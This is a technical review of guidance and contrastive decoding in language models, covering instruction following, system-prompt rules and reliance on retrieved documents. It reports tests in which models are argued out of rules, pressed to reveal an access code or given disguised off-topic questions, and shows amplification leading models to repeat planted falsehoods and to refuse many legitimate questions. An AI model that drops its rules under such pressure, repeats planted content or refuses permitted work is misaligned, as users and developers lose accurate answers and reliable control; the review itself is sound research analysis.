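For most tasks, the best value of γ was below 2, compared with 3 to 5 for images. Sanchez and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that removing the prompt may change a text prediction more than removing a label changes an image, and that the softmax function lets a single inflated logit reduce the probability of every other token. The exception to these low values was their study of chatbots with edited system prompts, where people preferred stronger guidance.

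### Comparison with temperature and instruction training

Sanchez and colleagues measured how guidance changes the entropy of a model's predictions by running Falcon-7B, a pre-trained model, on 32,902 examples from a collection of prompts. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. Guidance at γ = 1.5 lowered the average entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. If these figures use natural logarithms, the drop is equivalent to choosing among about 110 equally likely tokens instead of 220.

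Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy, but it can't change how the tokens rank by probability. Sanchez and colleagues observed that guidance reordered the most likely tokens "to some extent", so it must do something more. Their evidence is a worked example in which they ranked the vocabulary by how much guidance shifted each token, and they don't count how often the top token changed. They also found that the guided and ordinary predictions shared only about half of the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability. This is weaker evidence of reordering, since lowering the temperature would also shrink that set.

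The benchmarks are more direct evidence that guidance changes the order in which the model ranks tokens. When a test checks only the model's most likely next token, temperature can't affect the score, so any gain must come from a change in that order. When a test samples answers, as HumanEval does, a gain could reflect both the reordering and a temperature effect.

Sanchez and colleagues had expected guidance to resemble instruction training, since both make a model give more weight to its prompt. They compared guided Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. The two had similar entropy, but their most likely tokens were mostly different. These tokens overlapped more for longer prompts, but the correlation was only 0.05. Across the examples, the instruction-trained model's perplexity had a correlation of 0.83 with that of ordinary Falcon-7B and 0.70 with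 that of the guided version. Guidance had made the model more certain but, by this measure, less like the instruction-trained model.

### The cost of a second run

Running a model twice per token, as guidance does, takes about as much computation as running a model twice as large once. Sanchez and colleagues therefore compared accuracy for a given amount of computation, with and without guidance, on the nine general benchmarks. They found no significant difference on five. Guidance did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and the larger unguided model did better on WinoGrande and TriviaQA. They conclude that guidance generally performs as well as doubling a model's size.

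That conclusion is somewhat generous. The comparison used the best γ for each guided model, so guidance had several chances to do well while the larger models had one. Finding no significant difference among fifteen models is also weak evidence that none exists. On HellaSwag, the p-value was 0.012, just above the cut-off of 0.01.

Memory complicates the choice further. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, and guidance needs two sets of them. Suppose the smaller model's parameters take up P units of memory, and its stored results take up C units per token. The larger model needs 2P for its parameters and C′ per token. For a text of S tokens, the totals are:

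guided smaller model: P + 2C × S

unguided larger model: 2P + C′ × S

The memory totals are equal at S = P / (2C − C′), as long as C′ is less than 2C. The guided model needs less memory for texts shorter than this and more for longer ones. Even when it needs more memory, it may be the only option if no larger version exists, and training a small model costs less than training a large one.

Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance outperformed FUDGE, which multiplies a language model's probabilities by a classifier's estimates at each token. Guidance increased a separate classifier's score for positive sentiment almost five times as much as FUDGE did, and its score for non-toxic text more than eleven times as much. FUDGE was also about 100 times slower. Guidance needed only the prompts "That was a good movie!" and "Don't be mean", but Sanchez and colleagues warn that a classifier may work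 better when a suitable prompt is hard to find.

### Adoption by 2026

Sanchez and colleagues report that Hugging Face's software and llama.cpp, two popular open-source tools for running language models, have included guidance, so anyone running an open model can try it. But Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues wrote in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (May 2026) that guidance is "not widely adopted" for generating text with large language models, although it is standard for generating images from text. They give two reasons, both from work with models that read images as well as text: guidance doesn't reliably improve these models' answers, and models trained on instructions always expect a prompt, so an empty one makes a poor reference.

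The method has spread further in models that generate something other than ordinary text. *GATS* (Żołna, Cabi and colleagues, 2024) used the common formula with α = 0.5 to choose the actions of an agent that follows verbal instructions. *Joint Language Modeling for In-the-Wild Speech-Scene Generation with Distinct Token Representations* (2026) describes a system that generates speech together with background sound. It runs a language model three times per step: once with both the words and the scene, once without the scene and once without the words. Separate strengths then control how clearly the words come through and how well the sound fits the scene. As with the original image models, the developers removed each condition from some of the training examples so that the runs without it would work.

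*Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) studies guidance in image models that generate one token at a time. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) examines when guidance becomes unnecessary in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

For models that expect a prompt, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues replaced the empty reference with a contrary one. Of the several they tried, the one that worked best repeated the user's question and added an instruction to answer it wrongly. They used the contrast to train the model rather than to generate answers. They measured the KL divergence between the two predictions at each token and gave more weight in training to the tokens where it was largest.

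## Does amplifying an instruction make a model follow it better?

In the open models researchers have tried, moderate amplification usually makes a model follow an instruction somewhat better. The size of the gain depends on the model, the instruction and what replaces the instruction in the reference run.

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to answer only medical questions. If the reference run has no system prompt, the shift includes all of the medical prompt's effects, even any that come from merely having a prompt. Giving the reference run a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", limits the shift to what sets the medical prompt apart from the default. The reference prompt can also be scrambled or random words, which take up the same space but mean nothing. An opposite instruction, such as "Answer every question", makes the two runs' predictions differ most on the behaviour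 the developer cares about.

### Two studies from 2023

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on a chatbot, GPT4All-J, using a default system prompt as the reference. The default tells the model to write "an appropriate response". They wrote 25 edited versions, one of which asks for a sad response instead. They combined these with 46 user prompts and generated two answers for each combination, one ordinary and one with guidance at a strength γ drawn at random from 1 to 6. In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on which answer better followed the system prompt and which better followed the user's prompt.

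At γ = 3, or α = 2, 75% of votes favored the guided answer for following the system prompt. The two answers were about level on relevance to the user's prompt, with 52% favoring the guided one, and relevance fell only at γ = 4 and above. If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received about a hundred, for a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The 75% preference is far too large to be chance, but the votes could easily have missed a small loss of relevance at γ = 3.

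Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, tried four references with models trained to follow written task descriptions, testing them on 119 new tasks. The reference run received the description with some words missing and the rest shuffled, no description, a random word, or an "opposite" instruction that began "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked". Their formula subtracts 0.3 times the reference logits from the ordinary logits, which is the same as α = 0.43 with greedy decoding.

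The scores below are Rouge-L scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of a known correct answer.

| Model | Ordinary | Shuffled | No instruction | Random word | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Large (770 million parameters) | 41.10 | 41.68 | 41.79 | 41.77 | 42.21 |
| Tk-XL (3 billion) | 45.36 | 46.37 | 46.35 | 46.46 | 46.69 |
| Tk-XXL (11 billion) | 46.01 | 46.98 | 47.29 | 47.26 | 47.43 |
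| OpenSNI (7 billion) | 48.05 | 48.46 | 49.04 | 49.00 | 49.47 |

Using the opposite instruction in the reference run worked best for every model, but leaving the instruction out gave between 62% and 90% of the same gain. The opposite instruction replaced the task description instead of reversing it, so it left the reference run without a description of the task, just as a random word or no instruction did. That missing description probably accounts for most of the shift.

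Scores fell on some kinds of task, which the averages don't show. With the opposite instruction, Tk-XL improved on seven of the twelve kinds of task and got worse on five. Its score rose from 27.3 to 33.1 on word analogies but fell from 58.1 to 55.1 on keyword tagging and from 54.0 to 51.5 on question rewriting. OpenSNI's score on word analogies fell from 43.3 to 34.6, so the kind of task doesn't reliably predict whether a model will improve.

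The empty reference sometimes worked better than the opposite instruction. On a second collection of tasks, the opposite instruction raised Tk-Large's score only from 43.25 to 43.42, while the empty reference raised it to 44.57. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained on this kind of task description, gained the most, going from 23.6 to 31.4.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Tk-XL's score from 45.4 to 54.3, a much larger gain than any contrast gave. Using contrast with the examples added another half a point.

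Kim and colleagues noticed that the worse a model did when given only the altered instruction, the more that instruction helped as a reference. Contrastive decoding between two models similarly needs a weak amateur model. They also found that the ordinary model often gave the same answer, such as "True", throughout a true-or-false task, and that contrast made its answers more balanced. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cancelling a bias that the model has regardless of the instruction.

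### Comparing with no system prompt

Most chatbots have a system prompt with several rules, and models often break them. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts that people had written for real assistants and found that each had 5.1 checkable rules on average. In one of their test cases, the system prompt sets up an assistant to write sales emails and tells it not to engage with anything else. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for an email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, writes the email, though it should decline.

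The researchers applied guidance to this model, removing the system prompt from the reference run and adding the plausibility mask from contrastive decoding. They also further trained a copy of the model on examples of assistants obeying system prompts and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of test cases passed.

| Test | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Trained further, α = 0 | Trained further, α = 1 |
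|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying realistic system prompts | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Ignoring examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| Keeping rules that the user argues against | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| Guarding an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Length and format constraints | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |

For the original model, the gains on unrelated tasks and on constraints are well outside the margin of error, but the other three are not. In the test with unrelated tasks, the conversation contains 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of a task such as translation, which make the model more likely to continue that task. Guidance amplifies the difference between a run with the system prompt and one without it. Both runs contain the demonstrations, so guidance strengthens the prompt relative to them, which may be why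 it worked so well in this test.

For the rules that users argue against, the researchers tried two references, one with the whole system prompt removed and one with only its rules removed. The table shows the better result. With the other reference, the score fell slightly, to 60.7% at α = 1.

Further training helped more than guidance on all five tests, and adding guidance after training helped very little. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying system prompts. If so, training may strengthen the same mechanisms, leaving less for guidance to improve.

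The summary of results makes guidance look better than the table does. It compares the score at the best guidance strength for each test with ordinary scores from a different run. On the rules that users argue against, this gives a gain of 9.1 points, while the matched comparison gives at most 1.7.

A developer might also get the same benefit by moving the instruction instead of amplifying it. When the researchers moved the length and format constraints from the system prompt to the start of the user's message, Llama passed 77.9% of the cases without guidance. The best guided score with the constraints in the system prompt was 77.2%. On this test, guidance roughly made up for the model's tendency to follow system prompts less closely than user messages.

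The model can instead check its answer against the system prompt and edit it. This raised the score for ignoring unrelated tasks from 61.9% to 69.8%, a smaller gain than guidance gave, and lowered the score for keeping rules from 54.9% to 50.5%.

### Comparing with a default prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* that it is hard to get chat models to stop acting as helpful assistants. To move models away from this default, they use "You are a helpful assistant", or a very similar prompt, as the reference. They tested five open models with greedy decoding, so a lower temperature can't explain any of the gains.

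One test was IFEval, which gives models instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words without commas. The researchers put the constraints in the system prompt and the task in the user's message. Both runs contain the task but only one contains the constraints, so the shift in predictions comes from the constraints. The table shows accuracy under IFEval's strict scoring.

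| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

All five models improved at α = 1, but at α = 2 every model except Llama did worse than without amplification. The paper gives the average gain at α = 1 as 5.2 points, but the figures in its table average 3.1, or 1.7 without Llama. The paper also says that models with lower starting scores gained the most, but Qwen-2.5-7B gained only 1.2 points from the lowest starting score, and Llama gained 8.5 from the second highest.

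Mu and colleagues' constraint test, another adaptation of IFEval, supports the Llama result. Setting α = 1 raised the same model's score by 8.5 points, although their reference run had no system prompt. For this model and this kind of instruction, it seems to matter little whether the reference is empty or a default. The two studies disagree about where the gain comes from. Dong and colleagues found that Llama got the same score with the original IFEval prompts as with the constraints in the system prompt, so in their version guidance wasn't making up for a loss caused by moving the constraints.

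The paper also tests whether the wording of the constraints matters, using five phrasings with Qwen-2.5-7B. Strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1, so amplification roughly halved the spread. The paper describes the gains as a consistent 5.4 to 7.2 points, but its table shows gains from 1.2 to 11.6. The phrasings with the lowest and highest accuracy without amplification swapped places at α = 1. A developer who has already found a good wording may therefore gain very little from amplification, and choosing the wording before the amplification strength could miss the best combination.

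Another test put statements in the system prompt that favoured one side of a question about politics, ethics, personality or risk. The score, between 0 and 1, measures how far such statements can move the model's answers in both directions. With a single statement in the prompt, amplification raised the score for all five models. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 0.60 to 0.73 at α = 2, and Olmo from 0.83 to 0.91.

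Five statements without amplification scored higher than one statement at α = 2 for every model (0.85 against 0.73 for Qwen-2.5-7B), which doesn't quite support Dong and colleagues' claim that one amplified statement can have the same effect as several. In the detailed results in the appendix, amplifying one statement raises that model's score from 0.77 to 0.82, a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.13. The appendix also gives Llama scores of up to 1.04 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Amplification probably does make models follow an instruction better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

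Dong and colleagues found that an instruction needs stronger amplification the more it conflicts with the model's training. Format constraints, which a helpful assistant would follow anyway, worked best with α between 0.5 and 1. Instructions to refuse help, adopt slanted opinions or play a weak student worked best with α between 1 and 2. They recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still ignores the prompt.

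Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. IFEval penalises an answer as soon as heavy amplification breaks its format. The opinion test gives a higher score the further a model moves, with no penalty for going too far, so it will tend to favour a higher strength.

### Comparing with an opposite instruction

Dong and colleagues' remaining test of this kind shows most clearly how much the reference can matter. They gave each model a role in one of 21 fields, such as medical assistant, and told it to refuse questions outside that field. The test has 50 questions within each field and 50 outside it, plus off-topic questions disguised to trick the model into answering.

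They ran the test with the default reference and again with a negative prompt, which describes an overly helpful assistant that answers every question whatever its role. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Reference | α | Answers questions in its field | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no amplification) | 0 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Default prompt | 1 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
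| Default prompt | 2 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Negative prompt | 1 | 98.2 | 44.1 | 3.1 |
| Negative prompt | 2 | 97.1 | 55.3 | 3.5 |
| Negative prompt | 3 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |

With the default reference, the model learned to refuse, but at α = 2 it also refused more than half of the legitimate questions. Acceptance of legitimate questions fell for all five models, and for Qwen-2.5-7B it fell from 53% to 25%. The paper describes acceptance as stable or rising, which is wrong for this reference.

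The negative prompt largely prevents this. At α = 3, it produced about as many refusals of off-topic questions as the default reference did at α = 1. Llama still answered 96% of the questions in its field, and acceptance rose for the other four models.

Llama refused fewer than 5% of disguised questions at every amplification strength, although the paper presents the negative prompt as especially effective on them. The other four models all refused fewer than they had without amplification. Qwen-2.5-14B's refusal rate, for example, fell from 44.7% to 34.7%. The models presumably don't recognize disguised questions as off-topic, so a contrast about off-topic questions produces little difference to amplify.

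The benchmark also combines acceptance and refusal into one score. With the default reference, that score was highest at α = 2 for three models, at α = 1 for Llama and at α = 0 for Qwen-2.5-7B. So increasing α doesn't always improve the score, even for an instruction that goes against training.

In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) pair a positive prompt for each behaviour with a negative prompt for a competing one, for example "answer from the document" with "answer from your own knowledge". They then contrast the model's predictions under the two prompts and apply the plausibility mask. Their usual setting ranks tokens in the same order as α = 1.

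An instruction can have a large effect and still fail to change the model's answer. In their example, a document falsely states that the official language of France is English, and a question depends on that fact. Without the document, Llama 2 gives "French" a logit of 19.27 and "English" 12.21. With the document and the positive prompt, the logits are 17.58 and 17.06. The gap shrinks from 7.06 to 0.52, but the model still answers "French". Amplifying the difference from the run without the document would change the answer at a strength of only 0.08.

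Bi and colleagues tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one test, they gave the models questions with altered documents and counted how often the answer matched the document. The table compares ordinary prompting, PromptCD, and the better of two prompts designed to make models follow documents.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Better prompt | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
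| Llama 3 8B | 43.9 | 74.4 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2 | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 |

A better prompt without contrast achieved more than half of the improvement for each model, and nearly all of it or more for the two Llama models. But PromptCD reduced answers from memory further. For Llama 3, the rate of these answers was 21.0% with the prompt that suppressed them best and 6.6% with PromptCD.

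The researchers also tested honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 32.0% to 49.2% for Llama 3, but only from 48.6% to 50.8% for Mistral. These gains are relative to the ordinary model. The paper doesn't report results for the positive prompt alone, so some or most of the gain could come from asking for honesty rather than from the second run.

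The strength of the amplification affected the results here too. For Llama 2, an average of the TruthfulQA measures was 39.6 at the equivalent of α = 0.25, 46.8 at α = 1 and 44.9 at α = 4. Removing the mask had a larger effect. In the test with altered documents, 77.8% of Llama 2's answers with the mask contained either the document's answer or the one the model remembered, about the same as without contrast. This fell to 30.7% without the mask, because many answers no longer made sense.

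Contrasting two runs can also weaken an instruction that appears in both. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. The methods it examines contrast a clear image with a distorted or missing one, and both runs include an instruction to abstain when the image doesn't settle the question. The instruction has a stronger effect in the run with the distorted or missing image, so subtracting that run penalises abstaining, even when the model should abstain. The paper proposes measuring the instruction's effect with the clear image separately and preserving it, which takes three runs instead of two. This can't help if the instruction had no effect to begin with, as happened with Gemma-3 on photographs of food.

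### The models tested

All of these experiments used open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The method needs the model's logits, so outsiders can't apply it to the leading closed models. Mu and colleagues also ran their tests on closed models from OpenAI and Google, but without guidance.

Mu and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, without guidance. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 81.5% on ignoring unrelated tasks and 93.8% on following length and format constraints, higher than Llama at any guidance strength. A model that already follows its system prompt this well has less to gain from guidance. DeepSeek's R1 scored 69.0% and 74.7% on the same tests, below the best guided results for the much smaller Llama, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model follow its system prompt reliably.

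Amplification might also work differently in a reasoning model. If the chain of thought restates the instruction, both runs will contain the restatement, and the remaining shift may be small. *DoubtLess* (2026) uses contrast inside the chain of thought to influence how a large model reasons. It runs a second model with a prompt to be brief and a prompt to be verbose, and adds the difference to the large model's logits. The large model then writes the final answer without contrast, so the method doesn't test whether amplification makes the answer follow an instruction.

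The extra time is less of an obstacle. Bi and colleagues measured 1.65 to 1.79 times the usual time per token, slightly less than the doubling expected from running the model twice. That is still a large slowdown when a clearer prompt, two worked examples or moving the instruction to the user's message may improve instruction following as much.

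## Does it make models rely on supplied documents, and what if the documents are wrong?

Many systems search a collection for a relevant passage and add it to the prompt as context, so that the model can answer from text that is newer or more detailed than its training data. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. When the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the model often ignores the passage. Amplifying the passage's effect can make the model ignore it less, whether or not the passage is true.

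### The World Cup example

Shi and colleagues designed context-aware decoding to make models rely more on supplied documents. In their example, a document says Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the model is asked how many World Cups the country has won. Meta's LLaMA still answers "Two", partly because its training data are out of date.

The reference run contains the question but no document, so it gives the model's answer from memory. Adding the document can make "Three" much more likely but still leave "Two" ahead, as with the instruction in the four-token example. Amplification can then put "Three" first.

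The main test of knowledge conflict was NQ-Swap. It uses Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them, but replaces the answer in each passage with a random name of the same kind. A model's answer counts as correct if it gives the replacement. MemoTrap is the test with altered proverbs such as "Better late than early". Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for these tests and α = 0.5 for summaries, with no plausibility mask. The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with amplification.

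| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ, unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

These models date from 2023 or earlier. LLaMA had only been pre-trained, while FLAN-T5 had also been trained to follow instructions, partly on Natural Questions. Shi and colleagues think this is why it lost three points there. FLAN-T5 without amplification scored almost twice as high on NQ-Swap as LLaMA with it, so training seems to matter much more than the decoding method. Training has also helped with longer answers. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), He, Yen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to include exactly the claims it was given, and its score rose from 69.1 to 91.0 out of 100.

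Amplification did not always help larger models more on NQ-Swap, although Shi and colleagues report that it did. In their table, the gain for OPT, another family of Meta models, was 18.1 points with 13 billion parameters and 14.3 with 30 billion.

In summarisation, amplification raised LLaMA-30B's score for factual consistency on news articles from 76.8 to 87.8. Both versions sampled their tokens at random, which can cause mistakes that greedy decoding would avoid. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with greedy decoding, a newer model and a different consistency score. Amplification at a fixed strength barely changed the score on the same collection of news articles (from 91.4 to 91.0), but raised it from 76.7 to 83.9 on meeting transcripts.

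All of these tests treat the document as trustworthy. That is reasonable for summarisation, where the task is to report what is in the document. In NQ-Swap, however, the true answer in each passage has been replaced with a false one, and the false one is scored as correct. LLaMA's rise from 9.6% to 37.7% therefore means that it repeated the planted falsehood nearly four times as often. A developer wants this behaviour if the passage comes from a reliable, up-to-date source, but wants the opposite if a search engine has returned a bad page.

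### When the document corrects, misleads or agrees

If the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, amplifying by a fixed strength helps when the document has moved the prediction toward the right answer but not far enough, as in the World Cup example. If the model already gives the document's answer, it needs no correction.

Amplification works the same way when the document is wrong and the model's memory is right, but it then pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the capital of France and supplied a document that named Lyon. All four answered "Paris" without the document and "Lyon" with it, so amplification can only make "Lyon" more likely.

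Amplification has no effect if a context leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but in practice even a document that agrees with the model changes them, because it also affects the wording and length of the answer and which names are likely to appear in it. Wang and colleagues ranked the 20 most likely tokens before and after amplification at α = 1. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.56 when the document contradicted the model and 0.57 when it agreed, so amplification reordered the tokens about as much in both cases. In one of their examples, the model has learned that France hosted the Summer Olympics twice. Amplification corrects the answer when the document is a 2024 article that gives the number as three, but produces an invalid answer when the document is an older article that also gives two.

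Several studies have measured this trade-off. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions and wrote its answers into the passages, so that the documents would agree with the model. They call this test NQ-Synth. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divided Natural Questions by what each model already knew. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did the same with CounterFact, another set of factual questions. The table shows accuracy without amplification and with amplification at a fixed strength, always counting the document's answer as correct.

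| Test | Model | Document conflicts with memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap and NQ-Synth | Llama 3 70B | 51.6 → 79.6 | 88.2 → 64.0 |
| CounterFact | Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 57.9 | 90.9 → 79.5 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B | 38.5 → 40.5 | 73.1 → 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | FLAN-T5 3B | 45.2 → 39.3 | 52.2 → 35.7 |

Amplification lowered accuracy in every row when the document agreed with the model, and for FLAN-T5 it also lowered accuracy when the document contradicted the model. For Llama 3 70B, the gain on contradicting documents is about the same size as the loss on agreeing ones, so amplifying at a fixed strength improves overall accuracy only if at least 46% of the documents contradict the model. The share is probably far lower in most real collections.

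### Setting the strength at each token

The obvious remedy is to amplify only where the document conflicts with the model. COIECD, introduced by Yuan and colleagues in February 2024, is an early method that does this. It assumes that a document which agrees with the model should read like something the model could have written, so its tokens should be neither much more nor much less surprising than the model expects. A token's surprise is its negative log-probability in the with-context run. COIECD subtracts the entropy of the reference run, which is that run's average surprise, and flags tokens whose result falls outside a band. At the paper's setting of α = 1, it adds the shift once more to flagged tokens and leaves the others with their with-context scores.

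However, the formula doesn't quite do this. It applies softmax before the band, which cancels the reference run's entropy because that entropy is the same for every token. The remaining test uses only the with-context run. At the paper's settings, it flags the leading tokens if the second most likely token has more than a quarter of the probability of the most likely one. It also flags the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. In effect, COIECD amplifies when the model's prediction is still uncertain with the document in context.

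That is a fairly safe time to amplify. On the questions without conflict, FLAN-T5 scored 35.7% with a fixed strength, and COIECD brought it back up to 52.4%. With COIECD, Llama 2 13B scored 72.4% on these questions, close to the 73.1% it scored with ordinary generation, and 39.9% on the questions with conflict, up from 38.5%. But when Wang and colleagues tried COIECD on Llama 3 70B, it did slightly worse than ordinary generation on NQ-Swap and 4.6 points worse on NQ-Synth. Yuan and colleagues mostly assume that the documents are good and contain the answer. When they used passages from a real search system, on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, COIECD scored 16.8%, the same as ordinary generation, and a fixed strength scored 16.2%.

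Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, started from the possibility that the search has failed. They reasoned that a useful passage should make the model more certain and an irrelevant one less certain, so their method begins at the reference prediction and moves towards the with-context prediction by this fraction of the distance:

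fraction = entropy without the passage / (entropy without it + entropy with it)

If the passage cuts the entropy from 3 to 1, the fraction is 0.75. If it leaves the entropy unchanged, the fraction is 0.5. The strength α is the fraction minus one, so it always lies between −1 and 0, which means the method can discount the passage to varying degrees but never amplify it.

With Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, discounting worked much better than amplifying. The model answered 59.0% of questions correctly from memory and 60.2% with retrieved passages. Amplifying the passages' effect at a fixed strength lowered accuracy to 49.0%, worse than with no retrieval, while Kim and colleagues' method raised it to 64.9%. Most of that gain came from questions with unhelpful passages, where accuracy rose from 33.5% to 42.1%. On Natural Questions, however, accuracy with helpful passages fell from 61.3% to 56.6%.

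Kim and colleagues also checked whether their fraction could identify bad passages. The fraction at the first token was higher for a helpful passage than for an unhelpful one 73% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset. But they included only questions the model knew with unhelpful passages, and questions it didn't know with helpful ones, so a measure of the model's confidence before it saw any passage could also score well, despite containing no information about the passage. On NQ-Swap, the method gave the planted answer about as often as ordinary generation did. Kim and colleagues count this as a success because the altered passages are still relevant to the question.

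AdaCAD, proposed by Wang and colleagues, sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is at most 1. In the four-token example with the enthusiastic instruction, α is about 0.1, but "Oh" needs an α of 0.43 to become as likely as "The". AdaCAD therefore amplifies most where the context has already changed the prediction a lot, and little where the context has only a faint influence, which is where amplification could make the most difference. For summaries, where the divergence tends to start low, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3.

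On Llama 3 70B, AdaCAD scored 62.8% on NQ-Swap and 86.4% on NQ-Synth, in both cases between ordinary generation and amplification at a fixed strength. By these numbers, AdaCAD would score highest of the three if between 14% and 57% of the documents contradicted the model. In one example, a passage about Toronto's CN Tower gives separate step counts for two levels. Ordinary generation gave the lower count, amplification at a fixed strength produced two sentences about people who had climbed the stairs, and AdaCAD gave the right answer.

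Wang and colleagues also compared AdaCAD with a fixed strength that they tuned separately for each of five ordinary question sets. With Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD averaged 62.6% and the tuned strength averaged 59.2%. That comparison leaves out ordinary generation, but its scores on the same five sets, reported elsewhere in the paper, average 62.9%. AdaCAD's average advantage over ordinary generation for this model therefore comes entirely from NQ-Swap.

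### Two methods from 2026

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, wanted to stop documents from spoiling answers that were already right. Their method chooses one of three options at each token:

- If the divergence between the two predictions is at most 0.3, and the reference run's favourite token leads the next by at least 30 percentage points, it ignores the document.
- Otherwise, if the with-context run's favourite leads by at least 5 points, it uses the with-context prediction without amplification.
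- If neither condition holds, it falls back on contrastive decoding.

The researchers wrote passages for questions from Natural Questions. Some restate the right answer, and others are distractors that mention a wrong answer of the same type, such as a nearby year. The researchers tuned the thresholds for Llama 3.1 8B on three groups of 300 questions, so its high scores on those groups are weak evidence. The results on the larger set of distractors are more informative, and the researchers scored these in two ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

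| Scoring | No document | Document, α = 0 | Fixed strength | No-Worse decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60.4 | 36.2 | 11.4 | 66.0 |
| AI judge | 40.8 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 52.2 |

A fixed strength did badly under both kinds of scoring, and it was also the worst option for the other two models. The benefit of the new method is much less certain, because it gained almost 30 points over ordinary generation under exact match but less than one under the AI judge. The scores without a document are also odd, because an answer that matches exactly should also satisfy a judge, so the two rows may not cover the same questions. In two other tables in the paper, the new method scored about 30% on distractors.

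The method fell back on contrastive decoding for only 1% to 2% of tokens. Removing this option barely changed the results on a sample of 100 questions per group, so the method's effect comes almost entirely from choosing between the two runs. The first rule can protect an answer only when the document has little effect on the prediction. A persuasive falsehood changes the prediction a lot, so the decoder follows the document. On NQ-Swap, the method gave the planted answer 54.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for ordinary generation.

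Distractors affect closed models as well as small open ones. Tao and Agrawal found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 answered some questions correctly without a distractor but incorrectly with one. Tao and Agrawal couldn't test any of the decoding methods on these closed models.

Jiang and colleagues' method (June 2026) can raise or lower a document's influence. At each token, it compares the highest probability in the with-context run with the highest in the reference run. It makes α positive if the with-context probability is higher and negative otherwise. The size of α is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in AdaCAD.

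To test it, they assembled 6,471 facts and asked each model three differently worded questions about each one, without a document. They kept the facts that a model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. Then they added either an accurate passage or a copy with the answer swapped, using 400 questions for each situation. The percentages of exact matches for Llama 3 8B were:

| Decoding | Document corrects the model | Document misleads it | Document agrees with it |
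|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| Document, α = 0 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Fixed, α = −0.25 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 |
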